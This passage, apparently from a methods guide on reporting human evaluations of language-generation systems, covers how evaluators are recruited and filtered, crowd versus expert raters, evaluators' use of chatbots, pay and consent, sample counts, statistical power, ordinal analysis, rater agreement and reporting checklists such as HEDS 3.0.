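The country setting made the clearest difference. Workers outside English-speaking countries rated the same stories 0.66 points lower for coherence than the day 1 group did. Mechanical Turk did not restrict country by default, so if a paper omits the setting, readers cannot rule out a difference larger than many published gaps between systems.

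Even the full list of settings does not determine who the evaluators are. On day 2, with identical settings, agreement fell to roughly the level of chance. A handful of very productive workers can also supply most of the ratings, so the result may depend on who is online. "Recruited on Mechanical Turk" therefore identifies only the website. Its users differ in language, experience and care, and the study's settings and timing determine which of them take part.

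Filtering evaluators by country is an imperfect way to select for language ability. It excludes fluent speakers who live elsewhere, and some workers get around it by disguising their location. A short language test measures ability more directly.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that an evaluator works carefully. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of Mechanical Turk workers have a rate of 98% or more, because few researchers reject bad work. If so, a 95% threshold excludes at most 5% of workers. Bad work can also be approved on Prolific. In *Hey, guess what* (2026), a study of how people draw inferences from conversation, nine participants failed the attention checks (questions with an obvious answer, meant to catch people who are not reading). Automatic approval was on, so eight of the nine still had their work approved, and their approval rates did not fall.

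Recent studies set very different thresholds. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) required a rate of at least 80% and drew on a pool that Prolific had already selected for experience in evaluating AI. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, required a rate above 99% and at least 200 earlier studies. The lower threshold does not necessarily mean worse evaluators, since the first study's pool was more selective.

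The time evaluators spend may be a better sign of care than whether they met the entry requirements. Karpinska and colleagues removed everyone whose median time per story was under 40 seconds. This discarded an average of 42% of the ratings across their experiments, even though the workers had met those requirements.

Strict filters can also make evaluators unrepresentative of a text's readers. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) admitted only US-born people who had grown up speaking only English and had no history of autism, ADHD, dyslexia or other language-related disorders. That may suit an experiment on grammar, but the same filters in an evaluation of news summaries would exclude many of the people who read the news.

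Authors can explain why they filtered participants, as *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) does. This study of how people check medical information from AI required participants to have a degree and some experience with language models, so that they could engage with the material. It excluded people in medical jobs because they might have answered from their own knowledge. Those people would probably be suitable evaluators for a study of whether medical summaries are accurate.

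### Studies where the choice of evaluators mattered

Karpinska and colleagues also hired English teachers to rate stories by people and by GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The teachers gave the human stories higher ratings, while crowd workers who saw one story at a time did not. The teachers may have done better partly because they read more carefully. One worker's median time was 13 seconds per story, about a quarter of the fastest teacher's time. The teachers also found the task hard, and they spent longer on the generated stories and agreed less about them.

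For *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) recruited 780 untrained evaluators on Mechanical Turk, all in the United States, with approval rates above 95% and more than 1,000 completed tasks. Each worker read five stories, news articles or recipes and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, but only 49.9% when it was GPT-3, its 2020 successor.

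In a sample of explanations from the GPT-3 groups, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling and style, and 25% concerned content. Clark and colleagues then gave another 1,170 workers one of three kinds of brief training. The best, three practice texts with answers and explanations, doubled the share of reasons about content to 50% but raised accuracy only to 55%.

This experiment had no expert group, so it does not show that experts would have done better. Recognising machine-written text is also a different skill from judging its quality. But if evaluators focus mostly on spelling and style, their scores for "overall quality" may not reflect factual errors.

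The most direct comparison comes from machine translation. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, gave crowd workers and professional translators the same translations and the same scale from 0 to 6. These are some of the results for Chinese to English, with each translation's rank out of ten:

| Source of the translation | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
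|---|---|---|
| Human translator A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) |
| Human translator B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) |
| DeepMind | 5.07 (3rd) | 3.97 (8th) |
| THUNLP | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) |

Researchers who relied on the crowd's scores could have reported that a machine had overtaken human translators, whereas the professionals scored both humans clearly above every machine.

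The two groups differed in number of ratings as well as expertise. Each passage received three ratings from professionals but only one from the crowd. The crowd's ten averages also fell within 0.28 points of each other, so small errors could easily change their order. However, a separate group of professionals who marked individual errors also ranked both human translations highest, so the professionals' preference is unlikely to be a result of the rating scale.

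Crowd workers also seem to have favoured literal translations. For English to German, Freitag and colleagues included a human translation that linguists had reworded as much as possible. Professionals ranked it third, above every machine translation, while crowd workers ranked it fifth.

All these studies tested systems that are now far out of date, and findings about evaluators can stop being valid as systems improve. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) makes this point about earlier research that favoured crowdsourcing. That research used weaker translation systems, whose mistakes were presumably easier to spot.

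In 2025, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked people to decide whether each of 300 articles was written by a human or by a newer model, such as GPT-4o or o1. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. These people had no training in detection, so the relevant expertise was familiarity with the models, which few researchers would think to report. Like the experiment by Clark and colleagues, this one tested detection, so it does not establish who gives the best quality ratings for current systems.

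### Evaluators who use language models

An evaluator can paste a summary and the question into a chatbot and submit its answer, in which case the paper would present a model's rating as a human one. This is most harmful when researchers use the ratings to check an LLM judge, because the judge could appear accurate by agreeing with another model.

The first estimates of how many crowd workers use language models come from 2023 and concern writing tasks. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had Mechanical Turk workers summarise research abstracts, then looked for signs of model use in their keystrokes and text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up study, the estimate was about 30%. It fell by about half when the researchers asked people not to use models and made it harder to use them, for example by disabling copy and paste.

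These rates of chatbot use may not apply to evaluations. Clicking a number takes little effort, so evaluators have less to gain from a chatbot than people who must write a summary. But a click leaves no text to analyse, which makes chatbot use harder to detect.

Many participants now use chatbots regularly. In *Is That Clear?*, 147 of 180 people reported using generative AI at least weekly, though this figure describes their everyday use rather than their behaviour during the study. Ordinary checks may not catch participants who use it during a study. In 2025, Westwood built an automated survey respondent that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, so passing them is no longer good evidence that a person did the work.

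A paper should therefore report:

- the rule that evaluators received. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity*, for instance, participants could consult AI tools but could not rely on them exclusively;
- any technical barriers, such as disabled copying;
- what the researchers recorded, such as the time spent on each item or how often evaluators left the page;
- whether they asked evaluators afterwards about AI use, and promised that the answer would not affect payment;
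- how many responses they removed, and on what grounds.

Each barrier stops only some kinds of AI use. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) used a browser check to keep out automated participants. Such a check can stop a program from filling in the form, but it can't stop a person from reading a chatbot's answer on a phone. If the ratings must be free of AI assistance, supervising the evaluators as they work is probably the safest option.

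### Pay, consent and ethics review

To judge whether pay was fair, readers need to know both the payment and how long the task took. Participants in *Is That Clear?* received £3 for a task that took a median of 17 minutes, which is about £10.60 an hour. The researchers also promised a 20p bonus for careful answers and paid it to everyone who finished and passed the attention checks. Authors should report such promises because they could affect how carefully people work.

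The platform's record of how long workers spend on a task can be badly wrong. Karpinska and colleagues paid workers 20 cents per story. For one worker, Mechanical Turk recorded an average of 360 seconds per story, which implies $2 an hour, but the average time between that worker's submissions was 22 seconds, which implies about $33 an hour. Workers often accept several tasks at once and do them in turn, so the recorded time includes time before they start a task.

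Authors should also state whether they paid people whose answers they discarded. In *SpeechSplice* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, ten submissions were unusable because the researchers had set up the test incorrectly. They paid for all ten in full and left them out of the analysis.

One sentence on ethics is usually enough, either naming the committee that approved the study or explaining why the study needed no approval. Mei and colleagues, for example, explain that their study needed none because they and their collaborators were coding published papers. Evaluators should know about any risks before they consent. Clark and colleagues warned their evaluators that generated text could contain harmful language.

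Authors should also state whether participants could withdraw later. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) reports that participants could revoke their consent at any time. It also gives the exact dates of its two recruitment rounds, 21 and 24 September 2026.

### A compact example

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a PhD thesis Sun submitted in July 2026, gives a short but informative description of its evaluators. Twelve people recruited through Prolific ranked explanations of why an AI fact-checking system was uncertain about a claim. All were native English speakers from Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States. They gave consent, read instructions and completed a practice example. The task took about 20 minutes and paid £3, and a university ethics committee approved the study.

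The evaluation first appeared in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), which gives the hourly rate as about £9. The researchers set the language requirement because they wanted people who could fully understand the technical material. They acknowledge that the requirement may limit how widely the results apply.

The description includes no recruitment dates, approval rate or minimum number of earlier tasks. The researchers removed people who failed attention checks, but do not report how many they removed or whether the 12 include them.

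The most important missing detail is the evaluators' subject knowledge. Half of the 40 claims were about health, with evidence from scientific abstracts. The evaluators hardly agreed on these claims: Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 to 1, was between 0.002 and 0.027. The researchers attribute this to the complexity of the task and differences between individuals. Without knowing the evaluators' backgrounds, a reader cannot tell whether people used to reading medical research would have agreed more.

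Three more sentences would fill most of these gaps. With invented details, they might read:

> We recruited evaluators on 4 and 5 March 2025 and required an approval rate of at least 95%. Fourteen people took part, and we removed two who failed an attention check. We did not ask about medical or scientific training.

The last sentence is useful even though it reports something the researchers did not do. It tells readers not to assume any expertise.

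### Demographic detail and privacy

Details such as age and nationality can help readers interpret ratings, but they are personal information. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want papers on subjective or social language to report such details, including political orientation. They cite studies in which demographic background affected what people found offensive, and political attitudes affected what they labelled as sexist. They also warn that reporting standards should not push authors to collect sensitive data when doing so is unnecessary or unsafe.

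The amount of detail should therefore depend on the task. Evaluators' age and country could matter a great deal for generated jokes, because a joke may depend on a television programme that only some of them have seen. When evaluators count grammatical errors, readers need to know their language proficiency and perhaps their dialect, but not their political orientation. Political orientation could be one of the most important details when they evaluate summaries of election coverage.

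How much personal detail a paper can report without identifying its evaluators also depends on how many there are. *Is That Clear?* gives the sex, mean age and age range of its 180 participants, and nobody could identify a person from those figures. But if the evaluators are three PhD students in the authors' department, their ages, genders and nationalities could identify them to anyone who works there. The authors could instead report only what is relevant to the ratings, such as "all three are fluent in English and have worked on summarisation".

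The risk of identifying evaluators grows when authors publish individual ratings, since a colleague might work out who gave a system the lowest score. Authors can replace names and platform IDs with random codes and keep demographic details out of the ratings file. If they intend to publish personal details, the consent form should list those details.

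## Reporting the numbers of people, items and ratings, and the analysis

"Three annotators rated 100 summaries" can describe several different experiments. Readers need separate counts of people, texts and ratings to understand what data an average is based on. They also need a description of the analysis to judge how much the result might have changed with other evaluators or texts.

### Counts that should tally

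| Count | Invented example |
|---|---|
| People recruited | 14 |
| People whose ratings the authors kept | 12 |
| Items | 60 articles |
| Systems | 2 |
| Outputs | 120 summaries |
| Ratings per output, for each criterion | 3 |
| Outputs per evaluator | 30 |
| Total ratings for each criterion | 360 |

The total number of ratings should be the same whether a reader counts by output or by evaluator. Here, 120 summaries with three ratings each make 360, and so do 12 evaluators with 30 summaries each. If the totals differ, perhaps someone dropped out, the authors discarded some ratings, or one of the numbers is wrong. Describing this study as having "three annotators" would confuse the number of ratings per summary with the number of people who took part, which was 12.

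In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) report counts that agree with each other for a study of creative writing. They collected 441 evaluations of 200 short stories from 115 participants, or 2.21 evaluations per story and 3.8 per participant. Each evaluation covered 11 qualities, so the study has up to 4,851 scores. Only 441 of those are for overall creativity, and the other scores do not make the average creativity score more precise.

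Averages such as 2.21 can hide an uneven spread. Participants could stop whenever they liked, so a few may have supplied a large share of the ratings, and some stories may have had only one rating. Authors can show the range by also reporting the smallest and largest numbers of ratings per participant and per story.

The items in this study also need to be counted carefully. People wrote 100 of the stories, and five language models wrote 20 each. Because the people and the models responded to different prompts, the study had 200 items with one output each, not 100 items with two. A conclusion about any single model would rest on about 44 evaluations.

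Published counts can also be wrong. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, reused ratings from a 2019 study by Hashimoto and colleagues. Howcroft and Rieser say that study reported 20 participants who gave 25 ratings each, which would make 500. The released file for one of its three tasks has 4,000 ratings from 124 people. In the other two files, texts most often have 20 ratings, so "20" may have been the number of ratings per text.

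### Typical sample sizes

Among the papers that Mei and colleagues coded by hand, those that gave the figures had a median of three evaluators and 170 samples. Three evaluators was the most common choice (32% of papers), followed by two (20%). The number of samples ranged from 10 to 23,040. Mei and colleagues counted each unique example shown to evaluators as a sample, which could mean an input in one paper and an output in another. None of the papers used a power analysis.

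Samples were also small before language models became widespread. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined evaluations with rating scales from EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language technology. Of these evaluations, 69% used 100 items or fewer, 18% used more than 200, and 57% collected three ratings per item. The papers omitted the number of ratings per item for 34% of the experiments, the number of workers for 28% and the number of items for 7%.

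### Why the total number of ratings does not fix precision

Suppose that every evaluator rates both systems' summaries of every article. The difference between the two average scores then depends partly on which articles and which people the researchers happened to choose. Three kinds of variation matter:

- *a*, the system-by-item variance: A may do better on sports reports and B on court reports;
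- *b*, the system-by-evaluator variance: one person may like A's style and another B's;
- *e*, the residual variance: everything else, including evaluators' inconsistency from one text to the next.

With *I* items and *R* evaluators, the variance of the difference is:

2(*a*/*I* + *b*/*R* + *e*/(*IR*))

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one. An evaluator's general strictness does not appear in the formula because it lowers both systems' scores equally. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, make the same point about psychology experiments in which every participant takes part in both conditions.

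Researchers can reduce the first variation term only by adding articles, and the second only by adding people. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the same principle to LLM judges, where researchers can average over items, prompt versions and repeated runs.

The table uses invented values for a five-point scale (*a* = 0.30, *b* = 0.05 and *e* = 0.50). The last column gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for a measured gap of 0.3, which is the range of true gaps that fit the result reasonably well.

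| Evaluators | Items | Ratings per system | Standard error | Interval for a gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.207 | −0.10 to 0.70 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 0.183 | −0.06 to 0.66 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 0.258 | −0.21 to 0.81 |

For the first row, the variance is 2(0.30/100 + 0.05/3 + 0.50/300) = 0.0427, so the standard error is 0.207. Most of the variance comes from having only three evaluators. Even if they rated an unlimited number of articles, the standard error would fall only to 0.183, the same as with ten evaluators and 30 articles. In the third row, the problem is the number of articles, since ten give little information about how the systems handle articles in general.

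If all three evaluators rated everything, the first row matches the invented write-up, in which A scored 4.1 and B 3.8. The interval includes zero, so the result does not establish that A is better. The real interval should be wider, because researchers have to estimate *b* from the ratings, and three people are too few to estimate it well.

Treating the 300 ratings per system as independent would give a standard error of only 0.075 and an interval from 0.15 to 0.45, which would make A look clearly better. Judd and colleagues warn that ignoring one source of variation in this way produces far too many false positives and probably explains many failed replications in psychology.

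Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect on real labels. In one of their datasets, 123 people had judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. The researchers repeatedly sampled these labels to simulate two models, one with random errors added. With 5,000 labels, the *p*-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.045 when they kept each person's labels together. It fell to 0.019 when they drew labels separately for each conversation, as if different people had judged each one.

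In a second dataset, of toxic comments, the same people had labelled comments in batches of 20. The number of labels needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 once the simulation accounted for the batches. Both datasets concern safety, so the size of the effect may differ in evaluations of writing quality.

### One rating per text or several

Having every evaluator rate every item is often a poor use of a budget. Suppose ten evaluators each rate both systems' summaries of 30 articles. Each system gets 300 ratings whether the evaluators all rate the same 30 articles or each rate different ones, but using different ones covers 300 articles and lowers the standard error from 0.183 to 0.124.

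Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, reached a similar conclusion from nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments by professional translators. They simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings. They then checked how often a repeat of a study put the systems in the same order wherever the first study had found a significant difference. On a fixed budget, they recommend:

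- giving all systems' outputs for one input to the same evaluator;
- dividing the work equally between evaluators;
- collecting one rating per output, so that the ratings cover as many inputs as possible.

Card and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, more workers per item, but their simulations assumed that every worker rates every item, so adding people always added ratings per item. Both recommendations fit the formula, in which the useful change is increasing the number of people from three to ten.

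Authors cannot measure agreement between evaluators if each text gets only one rating. To measure it, they can have every evaluator rate a small shared set of texts and divide the rest among them. Several ratings per text are also necessary when the range of opinion is itself of interest, as with offensive language. This is one reason Pandita and colleagues favour more evaluators per item.

A write-up has to describe who rated what. A sentence such as "Each evaluator rated both summaries of 30 articles, and no article went to more than one evaluator" is enough.

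### Statistical power

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for at least 80%. In an illustration by Card and colleagues, 65% of all people prefer one dialogue system to another. A study of 100 people would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, but a study of 25 would do so only about 30% of the time.

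If A's true lead over B is 0.3, the designs in the table have even less power than they might appear to. These figures use the same invented variances:

| Design | Ratings per system | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 evaluators, the same 100 items | 300 | 31% |
| 10 evaluators, the same 30 items | 300 | 38% |
| 30 evaluators, the same 10 items | 300 | 21% |
| 20 evaluators, the same 120 items | 2,400 | 84% |
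| 30 evaluators, 10 different items each | 300 | 90% |

Low power also distorts significant results. With three evaluators and 100 items, a gap has to be at least 0.41 to be significant at the 5% level. If A's true lead is 0.3, every significant win for A will overstate that lead by at least a third.

To estimate the statistical power of real evaluations, Card and colleagues measured the variation between workers and items in several large sets of published ratings. They then simulated 200 experiments for each combination of sample size and true difference. With the higher of two variance settings, typical of most of their datasets, three workers and 100 items gave too little power unless the difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.8 points on a five-point scale). With the lower variance, detecting a difference of 0.2 points on the five-point scale would still take ten or more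 ratings for each of 100 items.

Their published estimates also show that with three workers and 100 items in the high-variance setting, differences in which system workers prefer contribute about 20 times as much variance as differences in how the systems do on particular items.

Authors can run this kind of simulation before collecting any ratings:

1. Decide on the smallest difference that would matter.
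2. Estimate the variances from a pilot or from similar published ratings.
3. Simulate many experiments with a true difference of that size.
4. Run the planned test on each one and count how often it finds the difference.

The estimates will be rough, so several values are worth trying. The paper should report these values and the resulting power. Calculating power afterwards from the difference the study found is no substitute, because that difference may be exaggerated.

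### What the analysis must state

- Exclusions: how many people and ratings the authors removed, by what rule, and when they set the rule.
- Aggregation: how individual ratings became a system's score.
- Disagreement: whether the authors averaged conflicting ratings, took a vote, or had evaluators discuss them.
- Agreement: the measure, its value, and the number of outputs and evaluators behind it.
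- Test: its name, what it counts as one observation, and how many tests the authors ran.
- Interval: the uncertainty around the difference between systems.
- Individual ratings: where readers can get them.

### Exclusions and stopping rules

Suppose the three evaluators in the invented write-up disagree about the systems. The first puts A ahead by 0.6, the second puts A ahead by 0.4, and the third puts B ahead by 0.1. A's average lead is 0.3. If the authors look at these figures, decide the third evaluator was careless and remove that person's ratings, A's average lead grows to 0.5.

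The third evaluator may have been careless, but readers can't tell whether the authors would have removed someone equally careless who preferred A. Setting a rule in advance, such as removing anyone who fails two of three attention checks, avoids this problem. If the authors thought of the rule later, they can report the result with and without the exclusions.

Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, suggest recording the plan for a study, publicly or privately, before the study begins. Preregistration websites time-stamp the plan. On a typical form, researchers enter the hypothesis, the exact analyses, the rules for excluding data and the sample size. They can still change the plan if they report what they changed and why. They can also preregister only the human evaluation, which suits projects where the system was developed through trial and error.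 A dishonest researcher could still file several time-stamped plans and show only one.

Fixing the sample size in advance prevents optional stopping, where researchers keep collecting data until they get the result they want. If two systems are equally good and researchers test for a difference after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 items, stopping as soon as a result is significant at the 5% level, they will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time.

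Authors who removed nothing should say so. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether they kept everything or forgot to mention the removals.

### Aggregation and disagreement

If three evaluators give a summary 5, 5 and 1, the mean is 3.7 and the majority vote is 5. After a discussion, they might agree on 1 if the third evaluator had noticed a false statement that the others missed. Among the papers in which Mei and colleagues found a method for handling disagreement, 38% used a majority vote, 24% an average and 17% a discussion to reach consensus.

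Some authors also adjust for strict and lenient evaluators before averaging. A common method is the z-score, which subtracts the evaluator's mean from each rating and divides the result by the standard deviation of that evaluator's ratings. Riley and colleagues recommend this only weakly, because it helped most in studies that ignored their other advice, such as giving all outputs for an input to the same person. If one evaluator happened to receive worse summaries than the others, z-scores can also hide that real difference in quality. The adjusted scores are no longer on the original scale, so authors should print the raw averages beside them.

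### Tests and intervals

Only 24% of the human evaluations that Card and colleagues found at EMNLP 2019 reported any significance test, while 63% used bold type or stars to mark the best result. Bold type shows which average is highest, but not whether another sample would put a different system first.

Where several people rate several items, a common choice is a mixed-effects model. It estimates the difference between systems while allowing evaluators and items to vary. Howcroft and Rieser give the specification in the notation of a widely used statistics package:

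`rating ~ system + (system|participant) + (system|item)`

The part before the first bracket tests whether ratings depend on the system. The first bracket allows participants to differ in how strict they are and which system they prefer. The second allows items to differ in how highly they are rated and which system is rated higher on them. If a paper includes this line, readers will have little doubt about which analysis was used.

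A confidence interval is especially useful when a test finds no significant difference. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, evaluators gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27. Each average had a standard error of 0.09, and the *p*-value was 0.569. They describe the two sets of stories as largely indistinguishable in quality, but these figures imply an interval for the AI stories' lead of roughly −0.14 to 0.36, so an advantage of a third of a point is still possible. The true interval may be wider, because the Mann-Whitney U test they used doesn't account for the same person rating several stories.

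The same study tested 11 qualities and found significant differences for two, authenticity (*p* = 0.025) and elaboration (*p* = 0.005). The more tests authors run, the more likely it is that at least one will be significant by chance. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0045 here. At that threshold, authenticity is clearly not significant and elaboration is borderline. Readers can make this correction only because the paper reports all 11 results.

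### Ordinal ratings

Averaging ratings can hide a difference between systems when the steps between labels are uneven. Suppose every summary from system A gets "fair", while half of B's get "poor" and half get "good". If "poor", "fair" and "good" are numbered 2, 3 and 4, both systems average 3.0. But if evaluators see a bigger step from "fair" to "good" than from "poor" to "fair", B should be ahead. Averaging assumes the labels are interval data, with equal steps between them, while an ordinal analysis uses only their order.

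Howcroft and Rieser recommend an ordinal version of the mixed-effects model. It assumes that evaluators have a continuous sense of quality and that thresholds divide it into the available labels. In their example of a six-point fluency scale, the lowest threshold is at −1.8 on a hidden scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 3.6% of ratings fall in the lowest category, "very disfluent". For a system that is 0.3 better on the hidden scale, the share would be 1.8%. The model estimates the thresholds and the difference between systems together.

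They compared ordinal and interval models on simulated ratings, based on six sets of published or newly collected ratings. The ordinal model detected true differences more often in every setting. With 50 items, it was about as powerful as the interval model with 100. Its advantage was greatest when differences were small and variance was high, and it nearly disappeared when variance was extremely low.

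These results probably favour the ordinal model somewhat, because the simulated ratings came from a model of the same type. The simulations also did not include two equally good systems, so they do not show whether the ordinal model is more likely to find a difference where none exists. Still, an ordinal model is the safer default for a scale with worded labels, because it does not assume that the labels are equally spaced. Authors who prefer averages can also report how many times each system received each label, so that readers can check whether the conclusion depends on that assumption.

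### Low agreement and useful averages

A figure such as "alpha = 0.42" needs context. A complete statement might be "Krippendorff's alpha, treating the scores as ranks, was 0.42 for fluency, based on 50 summaries that all three evaluators rated before any discussion." Each criterion needs its own value.

Readers may take a low value as a sign of bad data, but agreement measures how well individual ratings match, and most papers report averages. Averaging cancels out some of the differences between people. If two single ratings of the same thing correlate at *r*, the reliability of an average of *k* ratings is:

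*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI-generated drawings, applies this formula to an earlier collection of 11,075 drawings that people had rated for creativity. Two ratings of the same drawing correlated at only 0.39. The median drawing had eight ratings, and the average of eight ratings has a reliability of 0.84. Averaging three ratings would give 0.66, and averaging five would give 0.76.

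Averaging over many texts helps in a similar way when the aim is to rank systems. Riley and colleagues compared how pairs of translators ranked the same systems, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

| Rankings compared | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| On a single document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Over all documents that both translators rated | 0.69 | 0.85 |

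The English-to-Chinese translators agreed less about single documents but more about the systems overall, so a reader who saw only the first row would put more trust in the system rankings that translators agreed on less.

Low agreement is a serious problem when a paper relies on individual ratings, for example to check whether an LLM judge scores each text correctly. It is also a problem when an ambiguous question causes it. If half of the evaluators take "adequate" to mean faithful and half take it to mean useful, more ratings will produce a stable average of two different qualities. Authors can check for ambiguity by reading some of the texts whose scores vary most and asking evaluators to explain their scores.

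### Releasing the individual ratings

Readers can redo most of these calculations if authors publish the ratings in a file with one row per rating. Each row should contain:

- a code for the evaluator, the same one throughout the file;
- codes for the item and the system;
- the criterion and the response;
- the position of the text in the evaluator's sequence;
- whether the authors excluded the rating, and by which rule.

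Readers cannot reconstruct evaluator codes that a dataset leaves out, and without them nobody can estimate how much the result depends on who took part. Pandita and colleagues point out that datasets often lack these codes or contain only a single combined answer for each item. Howcroft and Rieser list the number of evaluators as unknown for three of the seven sets of ratings in their table, including one they had collected themselves.

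## Checklists and data sheets, and a completed example

A full account of a human evaluation contains dozens of details, and authors can easily forget some of them. Published forms help by listing the details in advance. Authors of papers on text generation can choose from at least four:

- the minimum list that Howcroft and colleagues proposed after their survey;
- the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), now in version 3.0;
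- the 20 details that Mei and colleagues looked for in their audit;
- the Responsible NLP Checklist, which authors complete when they submit a paper to the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

| Form | Length | Purpose | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum list (2020) | About six entries | The least that any paper should report | Evaluators, sample sizes, analysis |
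| HEDS 3.0 (2025) | 41 questions, plus 21 for each criterion | A full record of one experiment | Ratings per output, amount of pay, consent |
| The 20 details (2026) | 20 yes/no entries | Auditing papers and reminding authors | Definitions, rating scale, ratings per output |
| Responsible NLP Checklist | 18 questions, five of them on human participants | Ethics and reproducibility in general | Criteria, rating scale, number of evaluators, agreement |

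The minimum list covers the system's task, inputs and outputs; the name and definition of each criterion; and the exact question, response options and instructions. Authors can fit most of this into a few sentences. The list does not cover who the evaluators were.

The 20 details cover evaluators and analysis well, but they have no separate entries for the question, the scale or the definition of a criterion. Published guidelines or a screenshot would often show all three.

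The Responsible NLP Checklist has five questions on human participants, covering instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, ethics approval, and demographics. Guidance from ACL Rolling Review, the shared peer-review system for these conferences, allows authors to answer "no" to any question if they justify it. Authors could answer "yes" to all five without defining a criterion such as "fluency" or reporting the number of evaluators.

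HEDS has fields for the number of outputs per system and the number of evaluators, but none for how many people rated each output. Readers of a completed form for the invented write-up could therefore be unsure whether the scores are based on 400 ratings or 1,200. Kunilovskaya and colleagues include the number of evaluators per item in their recommended minimum. Authors who use HEDS should add this number, along with the hourly pay and a sentence on consent.

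Other forms suit studies in which people perform a task themselves to provide a human baseline, a score to compare with a model's. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 checklist by Wei and colleagues for designing and documenting these baselines. They applied it to many published baselines and found systematic shortcomings in how researchers had made the comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, also has entries for human baselines, including how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers who made no human comparison have to explain why.

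*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* recommends a checklist for evaluators to consult while they rate, not for reporting a study. It lists the response options and defines each one, and it can make ratings more consistent.

### The five parts of HEDS 3.0

Belz and Thomson first posted HEDS 3.0 in December 2024 and published it in 2025. No later version seems to have appeared, and Mei and colleagues still cite 3.0 in 2026. An author with two criteria has 83 questions to answer. These are some of them, reworded slightly, with possible answers for the invented study:

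| Part | Sample question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paper and resources (9 questions) | Which experiment is this form for? | The comparison of A and B in section 5 |
| | Where can readers find the resources? | In our online repository |
| 2. Systems (5) | What task do the systems perform? | Summarisation |
| | What type of output do they produce? | Several sentences of text |
| 3. Outputs, evaluators and design (23) | How did you select the outputs? | A script drew them at random |
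| | Did you already know any of the evaluators? | No |
| 4. Quality criteria (21 for each) | What exact question did evaluators see? | "How many grammatical errors does this summary contain?" |
| | How many values does the scale have? | 5 |
| 5. Ethics (4) | Which committee approved the experiment? | Our university's research ethics committee |
| | Do the outputs or responses contain personal data? | Yes, because news summaries name real people |

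Many questions have fixed options, which makes experiments easier to compare. Authors also have to state when they have nothing to report. For example, if evaluators saw no definition of a criterion, authors enter "no definition given". Otherwise, when a paper has no definition, readers can't tell whether evaluators saw none or the authors forgot to print it.

The form runs in a web browser and flags any questions left blank. Authors can save their answers and convert them into a document for the appendix.

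Each form covers one experiment, which means a set of judgements collected at the same time with the same design. According to *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, researchers probably need two forms if they want to write that they did different things in different parts of the experiment.

### Why the form splits some questions and repeats others

Version 1.0 had a single question about what kind of evaluators took part, with eight main boxes in four pairs:

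- experts or non-experts;
- paid or unpaid;
- known or unknown to the authors;
- including or not including the authors.

Authors were supposed to tick one box in each pair and then add details under "Other". If they ticked only "non-experts" and "paid", readers could not tell whether the evaluators were strangers or the authors' colleagues. In version 3.0, each pair is a separate question.

Belz and Thomson split seven questions in this way. Another of the seven had covered the method and score for both agreement between evaluators and each evaluator's consistency with their own earlier ratings. An author could give one agreement score and feel that they had answered it. It is now four questions, so a missing answer is easy to see.

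Authors complete the part on quality criteria once for each criterion because evaluators may judge each one differently. In the invented study, the questions, labels and agreement scores will differ between grammar and coverage of main points, so one set of answers could not describe both accurately.

Shimorina and Belz (2022) acknowledge in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet*, their paper on HEDS 2.0, that the repetition can be tedious when criteria share a scale and layout. They add that far fewer questions would be enough if the field had an accepted standard list of criteria. HEDS 3.0 includes a question about the closest standard name for each criterion, which authors can look up in QCET.

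### Preregistration

Researchers who preregister a study record its plan on a website such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted before they collect data. Readers can compare the plan with the finished study only once the record is public.

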